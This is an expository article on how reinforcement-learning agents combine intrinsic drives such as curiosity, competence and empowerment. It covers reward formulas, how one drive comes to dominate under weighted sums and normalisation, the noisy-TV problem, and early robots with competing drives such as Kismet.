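# Combining Curiosity, Competence and Other Intrinsic Drives in One Artificial Agent

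## What intrinsic drives are and how an agent is given them

In artificial intelligence, an intrinsic drive is a source of reward that an agent, such as a robot or a program in a simulated world, computes for itself. The reward may depend on whether the agent has met something new, become better at reaching a goal, or increased its battery charge. Researchers distinguish this *intrinsic reward* from *extrinsic reward*, such as the score in a video game, which comes from a task that somebody has set. They build drives into agents mainly for situations where the task reward is rare or nobody has yet chosen a task. Most of the ideas come from psychologists who were trying to explain why animals and children explore and play for no obvious gain.

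An animal has many drives at once and some way of choosing whether to eat, explore or practise. Most artificial agents have only one drive. Combining several in one agent is hard, and no general method exists for keeping one from dominating the others. The difficulty arises partly because the drives are defined by rewards that measure different things in different units, and some of these rewards fade with experience while others do not.

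### Reinforcement learning

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a number. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (its position in a maze, say), chooses an *action* and receives a *reward*, a single number that may be zero or negative. The *policy* is the rule that links states to actions, and learning means changing the policy so as to collect more reward over the long run. The usual measure of the long run is the discounted return:

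G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps after the next one is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A *value function* estimates the return the agent can expect from each state. It lets the agent learn from rare rewards, because an action that leads to a higher-value state counts as good immediately, even if the reward is many steps away.

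Reinforcement learning theory takes the reward as given. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the theory requires only a bounded function from states (or states and actions) to numbers, and that the same learning algorithm works whatever the function measures. Giving an agent a drive therefore means writing a reward function. Barto also warns against picturing the theory's "agent" as a whole animal. The learner is one component of the organism and the machinery that produces reward is another, so even the reward for eating comes from inside the organism.

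### Curiosity and competence in psychology

Clark Hull, whose account of motivation was influential in the middle of the twentieth century, traced all behaviour to primary drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and held that an animal learns whatever behaviour reduces them. Exploration fitted this account badly. Barto's examples include hungry rats that, under certain conditions, would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, rats that cross electrified grids to reach new places, and monkeys that press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A follower of Hull would struggle to explain exploration as something that became rewarding because it had led to food in the past. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn such an association. A learned reward also loses its power unless the animal keeps experiencing the pairing, while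 exploration stays rewarding without it.

Some psychologists responded by adding a curiosity drive or a manipulation drive to Hull's list. Robert White objected in 1959 that these were not drives in Hull's sense. Exploration does not correct a bodily deficit, and no final act ends it the way a meal ends hunger. An exploring animal also often seeks more stimulation, while Hull's theory predicts that it should want less. White grouped exploring, handling and general activity as *competence*, meaning effective interaction with the environment, and called the motive behind them *effectance*. White wrote that effectance "regularly occupies the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis". This is a rule for combining drives, with bodily needs first and competence in the time left over. The rats that explored while hungry suggest that this rule has exceptions.

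Daniel Berlyne asked what makes a situation interesting. He proposed a group of properties, including novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity, that all depend on comparing pieces of information, such as what an animal sees and what it expected to see. In his view, moderate amounts of these properties are the most attractive, while too little causes boredom and too much causes confusion.

The best-known theory today is Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory. In this theory, an activity is intrinsically motivated when a person does it for its inherent satisfaction, and extrinsically motivated when the person does it for a separate outcome. Deci and Ryan also propose that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness to other people.

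### Intrinsic, internal and bodily

Computer scientists adopted the word "intrinsic" and often used it to mean "inside the agent". Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (2008), treat this as a confusion and use a child's homework to explain the difference. A child who works to escape punishment has an external and extrinsic motive. If the child works because good marks may lead to a dream job, the motive is internal but still extrinsic, because the homework is only a means. Only a child who enjoys the problems is intrinsically motivated. Following Berlyne, they then propose a test programmers can apply, in which a reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing information, regardless of what the signals mean. A robot's reward for finding surprising sensor readings meets this test because any sensor will do, while a reward for keeping its battery charged does not,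 because it depends on one particular reading being a measure of energy.

A need is not intrinsic by that test. A *need* is an internal variable with a preferred level, such as blood sugar or battery charge, and the agent earns reward when the variable moves back towards that level. Barto instead describes a continuum, from behaviour that bears directly on evolutionary success, like eating, to behaviour that bears on it through a long and uncertain chain of effects, like play. The label matters little for the problem of combining drives, since hunger and curiosity compete for control of the same body either way, and it makes sense to count both as drives.

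An important feature of needs is that an agent can satisfy them. Barto compares looking for a specific web site, where the search stops once you find it, with looking for the best-tasting wine, where in principle it never stops. Needs resemble the first search, while reinforcement learning as usually formulated resembles the second. Satisfying a need can also change behaviour at once. In an experiment by Mollenauer that Barto describes, hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When they were well fed, they immediately ran slower, without first having to discover that the food had become less rewarding.

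### Rewards for knowledge

*What is intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) introduced a typology of intrinsic drives, which their 2008 paper restates. The two main classes are knowledge-based and competence-based drives. A further class rewards patterns in the current sensor readings, such as several sensors changing in step. Knowledge-based drives, which people usually call curiosity, compare what the agent knows or predicts with what it encounters.

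**Novelty** pays for events the agent has seldom observed. If P(e) is the agent's estimate of the probability of event e, the reward is

r = 1 − P(e)

A room that accounts for 90% of a robot's observations pays 0.1, and a cupboard that accounts for 1% pays 0.99.

**Prediction error** pays for being wrong. With ẽ for the predicted event, e for the actual one and the bars for the distance between them,

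r = ‖ẽ − e‖

If a robot's reward is its prediction error in centimetres, it receives 10 when a ball stops 10 cm from where it expected. The weakness of this reward is that some things never become predictable. The robot will keep being rewarded for as long as it watches a leaf blowing in the wind.

**Information gain** pays for a fall in uncertainty:

r = H(before) − H(after), where H = −Σ P log₂ P

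H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the bit. A robot that thinks a toy is equally likely to be in any of four boxes has 2 bits of uncertainty. If it rules out two of the boxes by looking, 1 bit remains and it earns a reward of 1. In this form the reward can be negative, even for a useful observation. Suppose the robot is 90% sure which of two boxes holds the toy, then sees something that makes the odds even. Its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1, so it receives a reward of about -0.53.

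**Learning progress** pays for predictions that improve:

r = (mean error earlier) − (mean error now)

If a robot's error in predicting where its own arm will go falls from 10 cm to 6 cm, it gets a reward of 4. The leaf now gives almost no reward because the robot's error in predicting it never falls, and a blank wall gives none because there is no error to reduce. The robot therefore prefers things between these extremes, roughly as Berlyne described, without an engineer having to set a threshold by hand.

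The two error terms must come from the same kind of situation, though. A robot that compared its recent errors with its older ones would get a large reward for turning from the leaf to the wall, even though it had learned nothing. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 version avoids this by measuring the error on a single situation just before and just after the predictor updates. The robots in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) group similar situations into regions and track the error in each region separately.

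Most of these formulas, in Oudeyer and Kaplan's versions, also include a constant multiplier, C. If an agent has only one drive, the size of C doesn't matter, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. If the agent adds two drives together, the ratio of their constants determines their relative weight, and neither drive's definition specifies that ratio.

### Rewards for competence

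Competence-based drives compare a goal that the agent has set itself with what it then achieves. This takes two levels of decision. The agent first picks a goal, then acts until it gets there or runs out of time, and at the end it measures the miss, m, which is the distance between goal and outcome. Rewarding a large miss would send the agent after the goals it is worst at, including impossible ones. **Competence progress** rewards a shrinking miss:

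r = m(previous attempt) − m(this attempt)

An agent can be given a drive to improve by rewarding it for reducing its error. If a robot hand missed a cup by 12 cm last time and by 5 cm this time, it receives a reward of 7. It receives nothing for goals it has mastered or goals it can't get better at, because its error on those stays the same.

The formula is the same as for learning progress, with the miss in place of the prediction error. The two can still lead to very different behaviour, because being able to predict something is often only loosely connected with being able to change it. Researchers disagree about whether prediction or control is more basic. Schmidhuber holds that intrinsic motivation exists to improve the agent's model of the world, and that control follows from a better model. Barto thinks prediction is useful only because it helps with control. For example, we cannot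 change the weather, but we can take an umbrella when rain is forecast. If Schmidhuber is right, a well-built curiosity drive might produce competence as a by-product, and there would be less to combine. Barto left the question open.

**Empowerment** is a measure of control that involves no goal at all. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its own later sensor readings:

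𝔈 = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the action, and S′ is the sensor reading that follows it. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that reading when the action is unknown, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is taken over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions.

In a grid world, a cell from which four actions lead reliably to four different cells has an empowerment of 2 bits. The action determines the outcome, so H(S′ | A) = 0, and H(S′) is largest if the agent picks each action with probability ¼, which gives −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. A cell where the agent stays put whatever it does has zero empowerment, because both terms are zero. Empowerment is also zero in a cell that moves the agent at random to one of four neighbours regardless of the action. The outcomes vary, but the agent does not control them, so H(S′)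 and H(S′ | A) are both 2 bits and their difference is zero.

When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. In Salge and colleagues' example maze, the agent can move in four directions or stand still. One step from an open square can end in five places (2.3 bits), and one step from a corner in only three (1.6 bits). The same calculation applies to longer action sequences, which can reach more places. Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, so an agent with many options has high empowerment whether or not it uses them.

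This makes empowerment a poor drive for exploration. It gives an agent in a highly empowered state no incentive to leave, even if the agent has learned almost nothing about the rest of its world. The agent also needs a model of what its actions do nearby before it can compute empowerment. Salge and colleagues therefore describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity. Oudeyer and Kaplan classify it as a knowledge-based drive because its formula uses probabilities and contains no goals, but what it rewards places it among the competence-based drives.

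### Several quantities under one name

Competence progress and empowerment are different drives, and there are others. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025), Lintunen, Ady and colleagues take four meanings of "competence" from the main texts of self-determination theory and look for a reward formula from reinforcement learning that fits each.

- *Effectance* is seeing that one's action had an effect, intended or not. The matching formula, from a system called RIDE, is r = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′). The top is the size of the change between two successive states, counting only features the agent can influence, and N(s′) is the number of visits to the new state.
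- *Skill use* is noticing a chance to use a skill, or noticing that one is using it. One match is DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which pays the agent when a separate network can tell from the resulting state which skill is in use. Related formulas estimate empowerment.
- *Task performance* is doing well at something one set out to do. The system RIG pays more the closer the agent comes to a goal it has generated for itself.
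- *Capacity growth* is getting better, or acquiring more skills. Here the match is the rate of change in success, which is competence progress again.

These meanings of competence reward different behaviour. Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026), who now count "at least three" meanings and no longer list skill use separately, show this with a very small model. Let s(t) be the degree of success at attempt t, between 0 and 1. If competence is performance, the reward is s(t). If it is growth, the reward is s(t) − s(t−1). Suppose an agent can repeat an easy task at which it always scores 0.95, or practise a hard one at which it has just gone from 0.20 to 0.35. The performance reward is 0.95 for the easy task and 0.35 for the hard one, while the growth reward is 0 for the easy task and 0.15 for the hard one. In their model, an agent rewarded for performance always does best with the easiest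 task available. An agent rewarded for growth picks the hardest task it can learn and drops it once the gains fall below those available from other tasks.

The human evidence does not settle which version is right. In questionnaires, people report feeling more competent as tasks get easier, yet players of very difficult video games persist through repeated failure and say they feel themselves improving. Deterding and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires mostly measure performance and so miss growth. That is plausible, but they acknowledge other explanations, and their model assumes people learn every task at the same rate.

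"Curiosity plus competence" is therefore too vague to specify an agent's rewards. A performance reward continues after the agent has mastered a task, whereas a growth reward stops, so the two will behave quite differently when combined with a curiosity reward that is fading too. Some formulas also mix drives already. For example, RIDE divides the effect of an action by a count of visits, so a reward chosen to represent competence also rewards novelty. Lintunen and colleagues leave open whether the different meanings of competence need separate formulas, and write that more work is needed on how best to combine rewards.

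## Why drives are usually studied one at a time and how one comes to dominate

If a robot with a curiosity reward and a competence reward learns to open a door, an experimenter has to retrain it without each reward in turn to find out which was responsible. With three drives, there are seven combinations to test. Psychologists have a harder problem because they cannot remove a drive from a person. According to *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), even a controlled experiment on curiosity involves other motives that are difficult to control or measure.

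Each added drive also adds a weight that researchers must choose. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019), which presents an exploration method with one intrinsic reward and one task reward, tried weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on the raw intrinsic reward, then three weights on a rescaled version, before settling on a different procedure with a constant of its own. Testing every combination of four weights for three added drives takes 4³ = 64 settings. Results also vary with the random starting point, so researchers repeat each setting. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of eight intrinsic rewards, used ten repeats, which would make 640 training runs here. Some researchers skip the search. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) multiplied the score in five Atari games by 1.0 and the curiosity reward by 0.01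 without tuning either number. The curiosity reward helped in four of the five games, and the paper left the best way of combining the rewards to future work.

Many papers also set out to find the best drive, and for that each drive has to run alone.

### Comparing drives one by one

Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2013), in *Which is the best intrinsic motivation signal for learning multiple skills?*, used a simulated arm with two joints and eight targets. Two targets were easy to learn to reach (fewer than 2,000 trials), two were hard (more than 20,000) and four were out of reach. The arm had a separate controller for each target, and a selector chose which controller would practise before every trial. The intrinsic reward went to the selector, so the drive determined what the arm practised but did not directly affect how it moved.

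One selector received a curiosity reward equal to the error of a model that predicted the arm's next position. Another received a competence reward. At the start of each trial, a predictor estimated the probability P that the arm would reach the chosen target. The reward was 1 − P if the arm reached it and 0 if it didn't, so impossible targets never produced a reward. The reward for a success also shrank as the skill became reliable, from 0.8 at P = 0.2 to 0.05 at P = 0.95.

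With the competence reward, the arm reached 95% success on the four learnable targets after about 130,000 trials on average. With the curiosity reward, it reached only 91% after 400,000 trials, slightly worse than an arm that chose its targets at random (93%). Any controller that moved the arm somewhere unexpected earned the curiosity reward, including the four with impossible targets, so the selector spread practice about evenly over all eight. In earlier work by the same group, a controller that received the curiosity reward directly kept exploring and learned no skill.

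The test measured skills, so it favoured competence-based rewards. Santucci and colleagues accept this, and write that knowledge-based rewards are useful for a different process. The ranking might have been different if they had scored the arm on how well it predicted its own movements.

Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, made a similar comparison on a physical robot, a Lego "crab" with one motor for its left legs and one for its right. The robot ran with four rewards, five times each, for 4,000 steps (about half an hour). The first reward was for novelty, and the second, "interest", was highest for moderate novelty. The third, for competence, stayed high for a situation until the robot could repeat that situation with only a small error in predicting its own future reward. The fourth was random and served as a baseline.

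Merrick looked for cycles of movement that the robot repeated, such as raising and lowering a leg. All three drives produced significantly more repetition than the random reward, but Merrick found no statistical difference between them in the share of time spent repeating or in the number of distinct cycles. With novelty or interest, the robot repeated a cycle briefly and came back to it up to three times, while with competence it repeated each cycle for longer and usually only once. The crab robot did not learn to walk with any of the drives, although a simpler robot with a single motor had done so with a variant of the competence reward. With only five runs per drive, the lack of a difference is weak evidence that the drives are equally good.

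One of Merrick's side results is relevant to detecting dominance. When an earlier form of the interest reward had no penalty for very familiar situations, the robot stayed in its starting posture for the whole run. It scored very highly for stable behaviour, because staying still counts as a perfectly repeated cycle. Merrick concluded that the stability score needs to be read together with the number and length of the cycles. An agent with several drives also needs more than a single overall score, which can look good when one drive has shut out the rest. Merrick described combined motivation systems as an open research challenge and sketched, but did not build, one in which variables such as energy and heat would compete with novelty or competence for control of the robot.

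The most systematic comparison suggests there may be no single best drive. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents with six different intrinsic rewards in randomly generated worlds of 100 states. Some worlds had a "sink" room that was easy to fall into and hard to leave, some had a "source" room with exits to many distant places, and some had a room where actions had partly random results. After the agents had explored for 2,000 steps, Gruaz and colleagues measured how many states each agent had found, how accurate its model of the world was and how evenly it had spread its visits.

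Information gain usually did best on the first two measures and novelty on the third, but the ranking depended heavily on the world, so testing these drives in only one world could mislead. Novelty was among the best rewards for finding states in a world laid out as a line with a sink, but among the worst when the same number of states formed a branching tree, because the agent preferred rarely visited places to untried actions and missed whole branches. Agents rewarded for surprise (unlikely transitions) spent much of their time in the random room. Empowerment did poorly everywhere. Gruaz and colleagues attribute this to the agents having to learn what their actions did, which made unexplored places seem to offer no control.

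In the same study, one agent successfully combined information gain and novelty. With a fixed, equal mix of the two, it came close to the best single drive on all three measures across 135 types of world. Yuan and colleagues also found that agents given pairs of curiosity-type rewards explored randomly chosen Super Mario levels better than agents given only one.

This is good evidence that fixed weights can work, but the case was easy. Both rewards encourage exploration, and because both are logarithms of probabilities, their sizes are roughly comparable from the start. Information gain also falls to zero once the agent has learned its world, while the novelty reward continues to favour whatever the agent has visited least. Novelty may therefore have controlled nearly all the later behaviour. That would not have hurt the scores, since the novelty reward is the one that spreads visits evenly.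 The published results do not separate the influence of the two rewards, and the mix included no competence drive.

### Four routes to dominance

The usual way to combine drives is a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a fixed number and adds the results. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the common form for an intrinsic and an extrinsic reward:

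r = λ r_int + (1 − λ) r_ext, with λ between 0 and 1

The same formula works for two drives, but it often leads to dominance, in which one drive determines nearly all behaviour. This can happen in at least four ways, each of which can be shown with simple arithmetic.

One drive can dominate another just because of the units used to measure them. For example, a robot's reward might be the unweighted sum of a prediction-error bonus, measured in centimetres, and its empowerment, measured in bits. In front of a screen of random static, the robot earns a bonus of 5 and has no control over anything, so its total is 5. At a junction it knows well, it earns no bonus and has an empowerment of 2 bits, so its total is 2. The robot therefore watches the screen. If its programmer had measured the prediction error in metres, the bonus would be 0.05 and the robot would stand at the junction instead. There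 is no natural way to convert between centimetres and bits.

In practice the differences can be far larger. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) measured learning errors in 57 Atari games. The size of these errors, which depends partly on the size of the rewards, varied by up to ten orders of magnitude between games and changed substantially during training in some of them.

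A fixed weight can correct for a difference in units at one moment, but it can't keep two drives balanced as one of them decays. Suppose the robot faces an unfamiliar room instead of the screen, and the curiosity bonus is again 5 at first. With a weight of 0.4, curiosity contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, equal to empowerment's 2.0. As the robot learns to predict the room, the bonus falls to 0.5, so curiosity contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, a tenth of what empowerment does. A weight of 4 would restore the balance, but it would have made curiosity contribute 20 at the start.

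Information gain, which Gruaz and colleagues compute from the change in the agent's estimated probabilities, can fall very fast. By their formula, in a world of 100 states, the first try of an action that always has the same result gives a reward of about 0.65, and the second try gives about 0.06. Surprise, on average, never falls below the randomness of the world. If an action leads at random to one of four equally likely places, its average reward stays at 2 bits however often the agent tries it. In an agent that combined the two drives, only surprise would remain after enough learning.

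Researchers who combine curiosity with a task have worried little about this, because they want curiosity to fade. Yuan and colleagues set the weight on the intrinsic reward to β₀(1 − κ)ᵗ, which shrinks at every step t, so that the agent explores until it finds the task reward and then concentrates on the task. When both rewards are drives, neither is meant to take over. One remedy is to adjust the weights during learning, which some methods do automatically.

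**Duration.** A small reward that arrives at every step can outweigh a much larger one that arrives once. At a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step has a return of

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

while a single discovery worth 5 adds at most 5. The robot will not make even a short detour for it. Ten steps away from the steady reward cost about 9.6, nearly twice what the discovery pays. The result depends on the discount factor. At 0.8 the steady reward is also worth 5, and below 0.8 the discovery is worth more. Engineers often choose the discount factor to suit a task or to make learning stable, and they can shift the balance between drives without meaning to.

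Burda and colleagues note that in some Atari games, including Breakout, an agent can get a high score when its only reward is a constant 1 for every step it stays alive. They therefore hid the end of each game from their curious agents, so that the agents' behaviour would reflect curiosity and not an implicit reward for survival.

**Linearity.** The last route remains even if the units match and nothing decays. Suppose a robot that pursues only curiosity earns 1 unit of curiosity reward and 0 of competence, written (1, 0). If it pursues only competence it earns (0, 1). A compromise, such as practising a skill in a slightly unfamiliar place, earns (0.4, 0.4). The robot could also alternate, spending half its time on each pure behaviour, which averages (0.5, 0.5). With a weight of w on curiosity and 1 − w on competence, the scores are:

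| Behaviour | Rewards | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity only | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| Competence only | (0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Compromise | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.26 |
| Alternation | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

The compromise never gets the highest weighted sum, because it always scores 0.4 and the better of the two pure behaviours scores the larger of w and 1 − w, which is at least 0.5. Alternation can tie with the pure behaviours at w = 0.5, but it never beats both. If an engineer gradually raises w, the robot will pursue only competence until w passes 0.5 and then switch entirely to curiosity.

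This changes when rewards have diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit counts for less than the one before, as it does when a drive satiates. A robot that has had plenty of one reward then gains more from the other. The last column of the table uses square roots as an example, and alternation scores clearly higher there. The square root has to apply to the total reward each drive has received over time. Applying it at each step would change nothing, because the reward at each step is 0 or 1, and both numbers are their own square roots. The agent therefore needs some record of how much reward each drive has recently received, which an ordinary reward function does not keep.

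A weighted sum doesn't always fail this way. If the compromise earned (0.6, 0.6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. The sum fails when doing two things at once, or switching between them, loses more than it gains. This is probably common for a robot with one body, which can't be in two places at once.

### Dividing each reward by its spread

The usual fix is to divide each reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which measures how widely the reward varies. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), which introduced a popular novelty reward, divides by the spread of the discounted sums of reward instead, because the size of a prediction-error bonus can vary greatly between environments and during training. Most agents with a curiosity reward seem to need some scaling of this kind. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, nearly all of the eight intrinsic rewards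 failed to produce exploration without it.

Dividing a bonus by its standard deviation removes the effect of its units. Suppose a bonus takes the values 2, 5 and 8 in centimetres, or 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 in metres. The standard deviation is 2.45 in centimetres and 0.0245 in metres, so dividing by it gives 0.82, 2.04 and 3.27 in both cases.

Dividing by the standard deviation deals with decay much less well. Early in training, an unfamiliar room might give a bonus 4 higher than a familiar one, with a standard deviation of 2, so the difference after division is 2. Later, when the robot knows both rooms equally well, random errors in its predictions still make their bonuses differ by 0.04. The standard deviation has fallen to 0.02, so the difference after division is again 2. The robot now has as strong an incentive to follow the noise as it once had to visit the unfamiliar room.

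How soon this happens depends on how quickly the running estimate discounts old data. *BYOL-Explore* (2022), another curiosity method, keeps 99% of the old average at each update and adds 1% of the latest batch, so after 500 more batches a batch has less than 1% of its original weight. The method adds 10⁻⁸ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but the divisor can still fall as low as 0.0001. A bonus whose standard deviation has shrunk to 0.001 is therefore multiplied by almost 1,000. That may help when curiosity is the only drive, since it keeps the signal large enough to learn from. In an agent with other drives, it lets curiosity keep influencing behavior long after there is nothing left to be curious about. Schaul and colleagues compute their statistics from everything the agent has experienced, which would avoid most of this magnification. The bonus would then fade relative to the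 other drives, as it did under a fixed weight.

Engineers have also encountered this magnification in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) reports a warning from the developers of DreamerV3, a general-purpose learning agent, that when rewards are rare and their standard deviation is small, dividing by it amplifies the noise and the agent explores too little. The remedy in that paper measures the spread as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles and rescales only when this exceeds 1, which shrinks large signals without magnifying small ones. But whether the spread exceeds 1 still depends on the units, so a drive measured in metres might never reach the threshold.

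The effect also appears in the training of language models. A common method generates a group of answers to the same question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The rewards differ ten times as much in the first group, but both groups get the scores −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Without the division, training improved faster and reached a higher peak reward.

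This problem arises in *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which adds a novelty bonus to the reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. When every answer in a group is correct, all of them earn the same task reward. If the bonus is already included, only novelty varies, and normalising the total magnifies even slight differences in it. *ExTra* therefore normalises the task reward first and adds the bonus afterwards. It also gives the bonus only to correct answers, so the model isn't rewarded for novel mistakes. On a small model, the bonus raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1%. Adding the bonus last protects the task reward partly because the bonus has a known range, which many drives lack.

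Duration is a further weakness. Schaul and colleagues point out that dividing rewards by their standard deviation ignores both the discount factor and any constant part of the reward. Suppose a robot has been living in a highly empowered region, where its empowerment stays between 1.9 and 2.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. After division it receives about 20 per step. A steady drive that was already strong has become ten times stronger because it hardly varies. Their own method divides the learning error by σ instead, where

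σ² = V[R] + V[γ] E[G²]

V[R] is the variance of the reward, E[G²] is the average squared return, and V[γ] is the variance of the discount factor, which drops to zero when an episode ends. This method brought the errors in all 57 Atari games into a narrow range, and was especially useful when one network had to learn several value functions at once. It makes learning more even but was not designed to decide how much each drive should count.

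A weighted sum stays linear through all of this, because rescaling the rewards only changes their weights. No choice of weights would make the robot in the table prefer the compromise.

### The noisy TV

The best-known case of one drive taking over began as a thought experiment, which Burda and colleagues then ran. An agent rewarded for prediction error should keep watching a television that changes channel at random, because it can never learn to predict the next picture. Even with a perfect model of the world, its average reward per step would equal the entropy of what it sees. A television with 16 equally likely channels would give it 4 bits of reward per change indefinitely.

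Burda and colleagues did not see this happen in the games they studied, so they built an environment for it. The agent started in one room of a simulated 3D maze with nine rooms and received a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. It could move forward, turn left or right, or do nothing. An agent with only this reward never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, the agent usually learned to reach the goal every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random.

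The television drastically slowed learning, but some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably when the experiment ran for long enough. The published curves track task reward, not time spent watching television, so they show how much curiosity interfered with the task but not exactly how the agents divided their time. The experiment could reveal whether curiosity dominated because it scored the agents on task reward rather than on curiosity itself. However, it set only one drive against a task and did not test how the television would affect an agent with a second drive.

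One way to filter out noise is to predict only those features of the world that help to identify the agent's own actions. This would exclude, for example, leaves moving in the wind. Burda and colleagues tested this filter in the maze, and it did not solve the television problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that the agent in effect holds a remote control, so the noise depends on its actions. Merrick's novelty-seeking robot may have coped well with noisy sensors because it lacked this control. Merrick suggests that random readings did not recur consistently enough for the robot to learn any behaviour that produced them, whereas an agent with a remote control can produce a new picture at any time.

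Schmidhuber's remedy from 1991, a reward for learning progress, gives the agent no reason to watch static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes robust exploration around such distractions as an open problem and proposes a new learning-progress reward. But learning progress also disappears in every part of the world that the agent has mastered, which is a problem for an agent with several drives. A curiosity reward that resists the noisy TV is therefore especially prone to decay, and under a fixed weight, any drive that keeps producing reward will eventually outweigh it.

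## Early robots with competing drives and adjustable priorities

Some robot builders avoided fixed weights by giving each drive a level that rises and falls with what the robot does. For example, hunger might grow between charges and shrink during them, so its level shows how well the robot has recently met that drive. Many of these builders borrowed from Hull or from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, where needs normally compete, so their robots had several drives from the start.

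### Kismet's drives

Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head with moving eyes, eyebrows and ears, at MIT in the 1990s. The idea was that people would look after the robot as a parent looks after an infant, and that its facial expressions would show them which drive needed attention. Breazeal (1998), in *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using "emotions", "drives" and facial expressions*, describes four drives:

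- The *social* drive runs from lonely to overwhelmed by people.
- The *stimulation* drive runs from bored to confused. It moves towards bored when nothing happens or when an interaction becomes very predictable.
- The *security* drive depends on whether the robot's predictions about the effects of its own actions come true. Its purpose is to keep the robot in surroundings where it is competent but slightly challenged.
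- The *fatigue* drive builds up while the robot is awake and sends it to sleep.

Each drive has a preferred range in the middle of its scale, and drifts out of that range if nothing satisfies it. The further it drifts, the more activation it passes to a matching behaviour, such as playing with people. The behaviour adds its weighted inputs from the drive and the surroundings, and starts when the total passes a threshold. If the threshold for playing with people is 10, a loneliness input of 7 is not enough when the robot is alone, but a face in view might add 5 and start the behaviour. A very lively person might add 12 and start it even if the robot isn't lonely.

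The most pressing drive has an advantage, but it doesn't automatically win. A lively person may push the social drive past its preferred range to the overwhelmed end. The robot then looks displeased and the person is supposed to back off, so the design leaves some of the arbitration to the person.

As an emergency measure, the robot goes to sleep if a drive reaches an extreme and nobody helps. Sleep returns all four drives to their preferred ranges, which prevents one neglected drive from staying in control indefinitely. But it does so without the contact or play the drives were meant to encourage, and a learning agent rewarded for keeping its drives in range might learn that sleeping is the easiest way to do it.

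Kismet's stimulation drive resembles curiosity and its security drive resembles competence, so its design combined both with other needs. The 1998 experiments did not test this combination. Breazeal left out the parts of the system that dealt with learning, and a person moved on-screen sliders to supply the input that would later come from cameras. The experiments showed that the robot's expressions could guide a person trying to keep its drives in balance, but they could not show whether one drive would dominate during a long period of learning. A blog post, *Monday, January 19* (2009), lists only the social, stimulation and fatigue drives for Kismet, and reports that later work with Breazeal added drives for novelty and mastery.

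### Separating a drive's level from its priority

How urgent a drive should be depends on the robot's environment as well as the drive's level. A half-empty battery is no problem beside a charger, but it may be serious in a building where chargers are rare. *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) therefore gives each drive a priority as well as a level, and lets the priority change during the robot's lifetime.

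The first step is to make the drive levels comparable. *An Anti-Hebbian Learning Rule to Represent Drive Motivations for Reinforcement Learning* (Kompella, Kazerounian and Schmidhuber, 2014), a later paper that proposes an alternative, describes drives in this tradition as running from "fully satiated" to "fully unsatiated". A robot's battery might be full at 12 volts and empty at 10, and its motor might be comfortable at 30°C and have to shut down at 80°C. If 0 is fully satiated and 1 is fully unsatiated, then at 11 volts and 50°C the battery drive is at 0.5 and the heat drive is at 0.4. The battery drive would still be at 0.5 if the voltage were measured in millivolts, so the choice of units doesn't affect the comparison.

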